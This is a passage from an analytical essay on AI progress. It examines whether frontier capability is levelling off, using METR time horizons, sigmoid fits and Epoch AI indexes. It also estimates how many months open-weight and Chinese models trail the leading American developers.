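The replies offered examples but no statistics. One person named Google, whose search results still seemed clearly better than DuckDuckGo's after DuckDuckGo had tried to catch up for over a decade. But DuckDuckGo had far less money, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a rival of Google's size would do. Another person suggested Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed Ethernet and much of the modern desktop interface in the 1970s and early 1980s. PARC was ahead partly because it could afford to give every researcher a computer, an advantage that disappeared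 when mass production made personal computers cheap.

A third respondent claimed that a few specialists in computational discrete topology had a lead of more than ten years. The respondent said this branch of mathematics underlies large systems for analysing maps and networks. The specialists had published almost nothing about their methods. The respondent also warned against confusing a technological lead with weak competition. Some commercial databases, for example, are far more efficient than any open-source one, but experts attribute this to good design rather than secret knowledge.

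A project that looks far ahead may just be pursuing something that interests nobody else. The United States first landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so since. By that measure its lead is more than half a century, but for most of that time nobody was trying hard to catch up. A rival may also be waiting to see whether the goal is worth pursuing, in which case it could close the gap much faster than the length of the lead suggests.

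That reply put American stealth aircraft in the same category because other countries had never invested heavily in them. That fits the 1980s better than the present, since Military Times reports heavy Chinese investment in both stealth aircraft and defences against them. ASML is a mixed case. It had no active competitor for years after Nikon and Canon fell behind, and China began a serious effort only when it could not buy the machines. The seven years since 2019 therefore overstate how long ASML could have held off a rival that had tried hard from the start, but China's slow progress since then suggests that ASML did have a lead of several years.

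## Whether AI capability is levelling off

All these ways of catching up would work better if the leaders in AI were already slowing down. *Position*, the ICML 2026 paper, argues that AI has passed its inflection point, which implies that they are. Most measurements since then suggest that they are not, but the best-known series has become too imprecise to show how fast the most capable models are now improving.

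### Why test scores always flatten

Charts of test scores are the most familiar evidence for a plateau, and the weakest, because a percentage has to flatten near 100% even if ability keeps growing. Item-response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests, makes this exact. It assumes that the chance p of a right answer depends on the distance between the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

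p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability grows by the same amount every year, the success rate on the question follows a logistic curve over time, like an improving chess engine's score against an opponent of fixed strength.

When models master a test, researchers write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the two tests are not comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend through them. By 2018 language models were outscoring people on a reading-comprehension benchmark, yet they were useless for most tasks. Language models kept improving long after scores on that benchmark had levelled off.

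The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to avoid the problem by applying item-response theory to many benchmarks at once. Because some models have taken both easy and hard tests, Epoch AI can link the tests and place every model on a single scale with no upper end. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this makes the index harder to interpret. METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a person needs for a task.

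### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, such as writing a function or training a small machine-learning model, and METR scores each attempt automatically. It also times skilled professionals on the same tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

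Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR fits a curve that relates the success rate p to the task length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimated h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in a March 2026 research note, a month after Anthropic released the model. The note's figures imply a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 70 minutes, 50% of those that take 12 hours, and 40% of those that take 24 hours.

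This logistic curve is a function of task length. Its formula doesn't include release dates, so it doesn't force the horizons to follow an exponential or any other trend over time. In 2025, METR plotted its first estimates against release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has sped up since. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6.

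The same post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Once this training uses a large share of the compute budget, it can no longer grow much faster than the budget.

In a January 2026 note, METR warned against overinterpreting time horizons. A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system works alone for twelve hours, since it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Horizons also vary by kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

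### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities has already slowed. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026, and it later became an ICML position paper.

METR had considered a sigmoid in its original study but reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR counted as the frontier of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

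h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ1 × d + δ2)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no unit, but with horizons below three hours it can only be minutes squared. The typical error was therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

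This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues scored their sigmoid and METR's exponential on the same data used to fit them. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, so the sigmoid can fit any set of points more closely. METR also fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimizing squared errors in minutes, then used the same measure to decide which curve was better.

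Fitting the curve by squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose time horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, is 16 minutes, while a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was at most a few seconds, is less than one minute. After squaring, the error on GPT-5.1 Codex Max counts at least 250 times as much. Only five of the fifteen models came out in 2025, so a few points determine where the curve bends.

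### How later models compare with the curve

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling in their text, but their inflection point implies a low one. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out five months after that point, so its horizon should be more than half the ceiling, which puts the ceiling below about five and a half hours. A logistic curve that also passes close to the other 2025 models levels off at roughly three and a half hours.

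| AI system | Release | 50% time horizon | Version of METR's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max (last in the fit) | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 h | Revised |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | Revised |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 h | Revised |

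METR had published the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, before the preprint appeared. It was already above three and a half hours on the original suite, although its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after the analysis scored far above the fitted curve.

METR changed its method in the meantime, which complicates the comparison. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

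A fairer test compares two models on the revised suite. If the sigmoid were right, GPT-5 would already have been above half the ceiling in August 2025, so no later model could reach twice its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-5's horizon at about 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12, four times as long. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 begins at about 5 hours, less than twice GPT-5's horizon, so this result alone does not rule out the sigmoid. Together with the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, it makes an inflection point in June 2025 very hard to defend.

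### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in late 2024, developers have trained language models to reason at length before they answer. The two-part model treats this as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit to METR's data, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. When Ge and colleagues replaced the logistic curves with exponentials, the squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. With splines, a more flexible type of curve, it was 512.

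The two-part model is harder to refute than the simple sigmoid. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, so results from spring 2026 cannot disprove the plateau. Those results were above both forecasts, partly because METR had revised its task suite. A doubling every seven months from 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 gives less than six hours by July 2026.

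Ge and colleagues prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last midpoint. A more general result follows from the logistic equation. The percentage growth rate of one logistic curve is r(1 − C/K), which starts near r and only ever falls. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors:

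growth rate of the product = r1(1 − C1/K1) + r2(1 − C2/K2) + ...

The growth rate of a product of logistic curves is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each of those rates falls over time, so the sum falls too. If three factors each have r = 1 a year and mature one after another, the sum starts near 3, drops to about 2, then to about 1, and finally towards zero. On a logarithmic chart, where the slope shows percentage growth, a product of a fixed set of logistic curves can therefore only get flatter.

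The line for METR's horizons on the logarithmic chart instead became steeper after 2024. The two-part model can reproduce this only because of the "1 +" in its formula. While reasoning contributes almost nothing, the factor in brackets stays close to 1 and adds no growth. Once reasoning starts to contribute more, the factor rises and adds growth. An acceleration on the logarithmic chart therefore means that a new component has arrived or that some component does not follow a logistic curve.

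On this account, the future of the trend depends on whether another advance follows reasoning, as jets followed propellers. Ge and colleagues say that one can answer this only with knowledge of the field, and they leave the question to others.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and they call their comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimize different things. They have not tested the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply, and they left out other sources of progress, such as better data, about which companies publish little. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The ICML version changed the preprint's title from a question to a flat denial, although its abstract repeats this disclaimer. Their estimated inflection date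 of June 2025 proved at least as fragile as the forecasts they criticized.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A stricter way to compare curves is to fit them to early data and score them on later data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark.

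Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which for the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth. The second was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and the third was a line that could break at some date. The other five bent upwards, from a very gentle acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the first few models, measured its prediction error over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the procedure.

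Three of the four measures had accelerated. The pair of straight lines predicted them best overall, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted them well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

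None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared has a ceiling, so it could not have found a logistic curve even if one would have fitted best. The results are still evidence against a recent slowdown on the first three measures. If progress had been slowing by early 2026, the upward-bending curves would have overestimated it, and the single straight line, the slowest-growing option, should have performed best.

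Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute much of the recent progress to reasoning models. Epoch AI treats that contribution as a straight line, while Ge and colleagues treat it as the steep part of an S-curve. The trend is still young, and the two shapes look alike until late in the curve.

Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures mostly concern programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

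### Unequal steps on the time scale

Even if the time horizon were measured perfectly, its growth could speed up or slow down while ability kept growing at the same rate. METR's formula is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for the systems, and fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty.

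The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's suite was therefore hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, mainly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

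A flat stretch can make steady growth in AI ability look on a chart like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. For example, suppose ability grows at a constant pace and the horizon doubles every four months, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where a flat stretch lets it double every month. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is about four doublings, so it would take four months instead of sixteen. The horizon would then return to doubling every four months.

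Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their ability estimates without converting them into minutes, the rescaled plot matched METR's chart almost exactly. The flat stretch alone therefore does not explain the steady rise up to the spring of 2026.

They are less confident about longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising evenly with the time a task takes a human once that time exceeds a day, and new flat or steep stretches may appear. If hundred-hour tasks were disproportionately hard for AI, horizons would seem to level off there even though ability continued to grow.

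Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, suspects that the distortion will go in the other direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares a long software project to a primary-school mathematics test with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. An AI system that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might be able to divide a much larger project into pieces of that size, and its horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take, instead of one person working alone.

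### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but it can also saturate because METR calculates it from success rates on a fixed set of tasks. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the set contains enough tasks that the model fails. If a model passed every task every time, the best-fitting value of h would be infinite. When a time horizon saturates, the estimate becomes imprecise instead of flattening as a percentage score does.

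Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. According to Cotra, the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

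Because so few hard tasks are left, the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's method. METR worked out several alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6 in its March note.

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
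| Using only private tasks and correcting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because better results produce a shorter horizon. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so without them it can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

The correction for errors matters because METR's task lengths are uncertain. About 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Among uncertain estimates, the largest are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes.

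Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. On its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the existing tasks. The revised suite therefore could not reveal a plateau or further acceleration beyond that length.

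### Measurements from autumn 2026

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented them on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

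Poor results on judgement suggest that the exponential trend describes only part of what people mean by AI capability. They are not evidence that capability is levelling off, because results can be poor and still be improving.

Data from inside AI companies show how AI performs on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because success rates can't exceed 100%, the odds of success give a better idea of the pace of improvement. The odds rose by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

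Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that the 80% time horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's suite was about four hours. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

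Much of the disagreement about growth comes from the choice between 50% and 80% success. A rough estimate comes from fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the same data can show rapid progress on tasks that an agent may fail half the time and very little on tasks where it has to be reliable.

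The strongest claim of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI that helps with research and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

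The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with the frontier for part of this period, so its progress overstates how much the frontier accelerated. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

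METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. This is more direct evidence about whether a plateau is coming than any fitted curve, because it concerns the causes of progress. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

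## How long leads in AI have lasted

The best AI models were still improving in 2026, so trailing developers had to improve quickly just to avoid falling further behind. In most measurements from that year, the best open-weight and Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. The top model usually leads for only a few weeks before another overtakes it, although the next leader often comes from the same company.

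### Reading a chart across or up

On a chart of capability against time, the horizontal distance between the leader's and follower's curves is the time lead, and the vertical distance is the capability gap.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example of both. In mid-June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind reading across and nine points behind reading up.

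The gap in scores between two models shrinks on any test that models have nearly mastered. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the same tests on GLM-5.2 and on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. The scores below, in percent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Difference |
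|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

Someone who looked only at the first two rows would report that the two models had converged. Readers therefore learn little from a report of convergence unless they know which gap has shrunk and on what kind of test.

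Reading across avoids this illusion but is imprecise on a nearly mastered test. The leader's curve is almost flat there, so an error of one point in the follower's score can shift the estimated date when the leader had the same score by many months.

### Changes at the top

Epoch AI has identified the model with the highest score on its capabilities index, the ECI, on every date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Among these models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

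The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but the lead often passed between models from the same company. For example, GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days. Grouping the scores in Epoch AI's table by company gives much longer leads.

| Company in first place | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
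| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still first in mid-June 2026 | At least 187 |

By this count, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks of a 21-month period. How long a single model stays on top depends partly on how often companies release models. A leading company that releases a small improvement every month will keep replacing its own top model, even if no rival is getting closer. The drop from 352 days to seven weeks therefore exaggerates how much competition has increased.

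However, OpenAI's margins were often tiny. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models' scores differ by 0.3 points. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, whose score of 161.3 had a confidence interval from 158 to 170. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

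Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In the data from late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, which put it in the lead for two weeks in February and March. In the later data used for the table, it scored 155.1 and never led.

### Open-weight models

To measure how far behind open-weight models are, Epoch AI took the best one available on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the older model.

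The average gap on the same date was 8 ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress. The stricter figure of six months fits this gap better than the headline figure of four months, under which a model can count as having caught up while still somewhat weaker.

Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag seems to have grown slightly.

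Tests of hacking ability seemed to show the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched one released five months earlier.

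AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the result does not measure the lag in other capabilities. The result also does not show how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

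Newer results show slightly longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind closed models on an index of cyber tests. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. These tests differ from AISI's, so the longer lags do not prove that the gap has widened since July.

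### The United States and China

Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so the national gap is close to the open-weight gap. Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

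By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, states that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its evidence comes from the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores similar to Elo ratings. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 39 points, or 2.7%.

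Only differences matter on an Elo scale, so the percentage is not meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the percentage to 1.6% without changing any prediction. With a 39-point lead, the American model should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one.

The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals roughly five months, in line with the other estimates. The gap had grown from 5 points in February 2025. Stanford HAI's claim is reasonable as a description of how similar the two countries' models seem to voters, but its own figures do not show that China has eliminated the time lag.

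The time lead also depends on the choice of test. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of them. scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the list included no tests of cybersecurity or of long documents, and hardly any serious mathematics.

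scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The estimates probably differ because the indexes test different skills. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to work as an agent and to short programming tasks, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. The Artificial Analysis index also has an upper limit, which the ECI lacks, but this cannot explain the difference because a lead measured in time does not depend on the scale.

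The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is also too precise. It is based only on the release dates of the two American models whose scores fall on either side of Kimi K3's. The confidence interval for Kimi K3's score, from 153.9 to 158.2, would allow a lag of about three to seven months.

The figures above measure past lags, but how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier has to be forecast. By extending recent trends, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. This lag is longer than the past ones because Mythos Preview was a large jump. The forecast assumes that a linear trend will continue for most of a year.

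| Follower | Test | Period or date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Overall capability | July 2026 | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 (scaling01) | Preliminary ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
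| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |

In these estimates, the leader's and follower's curves seem to rise side by side. The follower's delay stays within a few months of the same length and shows no clear trend towards zero.

### What a four-month lag is worth

A four-month lag represents a larger capability gap when the frontier is moving faster. At about 15 ECI points a year, the gap is about 5 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7 four months later).

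On METR's time horizon, which grows exponentially, the lag corresponds to a ratio:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this formula to a leader with a 12-hour horizon. METR estimated the shortest doubling time in January 2026 from models released since 2024, and the longest from its full series since 2019. scaling01 uses the middle value.

| Doubling time | Ratio of horizons | Follower's horizon |
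|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.6 | 4 h 40 min |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 6 h |
| 196 days | 1.5 | 7 h 50 min |

A ratio of 2 makes a modest difference on any one task. If success falls with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, the follower completes about 40% of tasks at the length where the leader completes 50%. On shorter tasks, where the leader completes 95%, the follower completes about 93%.

A delay of the same length now means a larger gap in scores than it used to. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024. At the earlier pace, a four-month lag meant a gap of less than 3 points.

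### What public rankings miss

Rankings include only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low because leading companies do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition.

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Epoch AI's index has no score for the model, but scaling01 estimated one of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The highest-scoring model at that time, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.9. If the estimate is right, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI's public models for up to two months, until GPT-5.5 Pro drew level on 23 April. The table of companies above nevertheless shows OpenAI leading throughout that time.

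Followers also keep models to themselves before release, so only the difference between the two delays distorts the lag:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If the public lag is five months, and the leader holds its models back for three months while the follower holds its models back for one, the true lag is seven months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. scaling01 suspects that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month.

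Rankings also don't measure how many copies of a model a developer can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as much computing power, it can run ten times as many copies. scaling01 argues that this would matter a great deal in a war or an all-out race, and that the gap between the United States and China is larger than the index indicates.

A follower's model can be cheaper to run than the leader's. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt by Claude therefore costs as much as about 71 by DeepSeek's model. The lower price is an advantage if an occasional success is enough and is easy to recognize, but it helps little if the cheaper model gets stuck at the same step every time.

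Developers can also raise a model's scores by tuning it to well-known tests. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI has kept private. A forum post that compared 17 benchmarks found a similar pattern, with open-weight models about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. According to the post, some private results may be too low because outside companies had hosted the open-weight models badly.

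American companies tune their models too. Stanford HAI notes that critics accused Meta in 2025 of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, though Meta disputed this. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who showed that training on data like the Arena's improves a model's results on Arena-based tests. Tuning makes all public scores less reliable, but the results on private tests suggest that it currently raises the followers' scores more than the leaders'.

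### One company or a small group

A group of companies can stay ahead of its competitors even if no member leads for long. Suppose three companies each release a new model every 21 weeks, staggered so that one comes out every seven weeks, and each model is slightly better than the last. No model leads for more than seven weeks. But a fourth company that is always five months behind never reaches first place, so the group keeps its lead for as long as this pattern continues.

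The gap between the leading AI companies has narrowed considerably. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was 205 Arena points ahead of Google's, enough to win about 76% of votes against it. By March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and the first-place company's model would be expected to win only 53% of votes against the fourth's.

The group has no sharp boundary, however. The best Chinese model was only 17 points behind OpenAI's, or a little over two months at the American pace of improvement. The group's lead therefore depends on whether one measures it from the first member or the last.

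Companies can also leave the leading group and return. Meta's best Arena score hardly changed after early 2025, and in March 2026 it was 168 points behind Anthropic's. The next month Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on the ECI, about the level OpenAI had reached four months earlier.

A company that wants to dominate its rivals needs a lead of its own, but the "governance window" that Gundlach and colleagues describe depends on the group's lead. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A developer cannot withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them.

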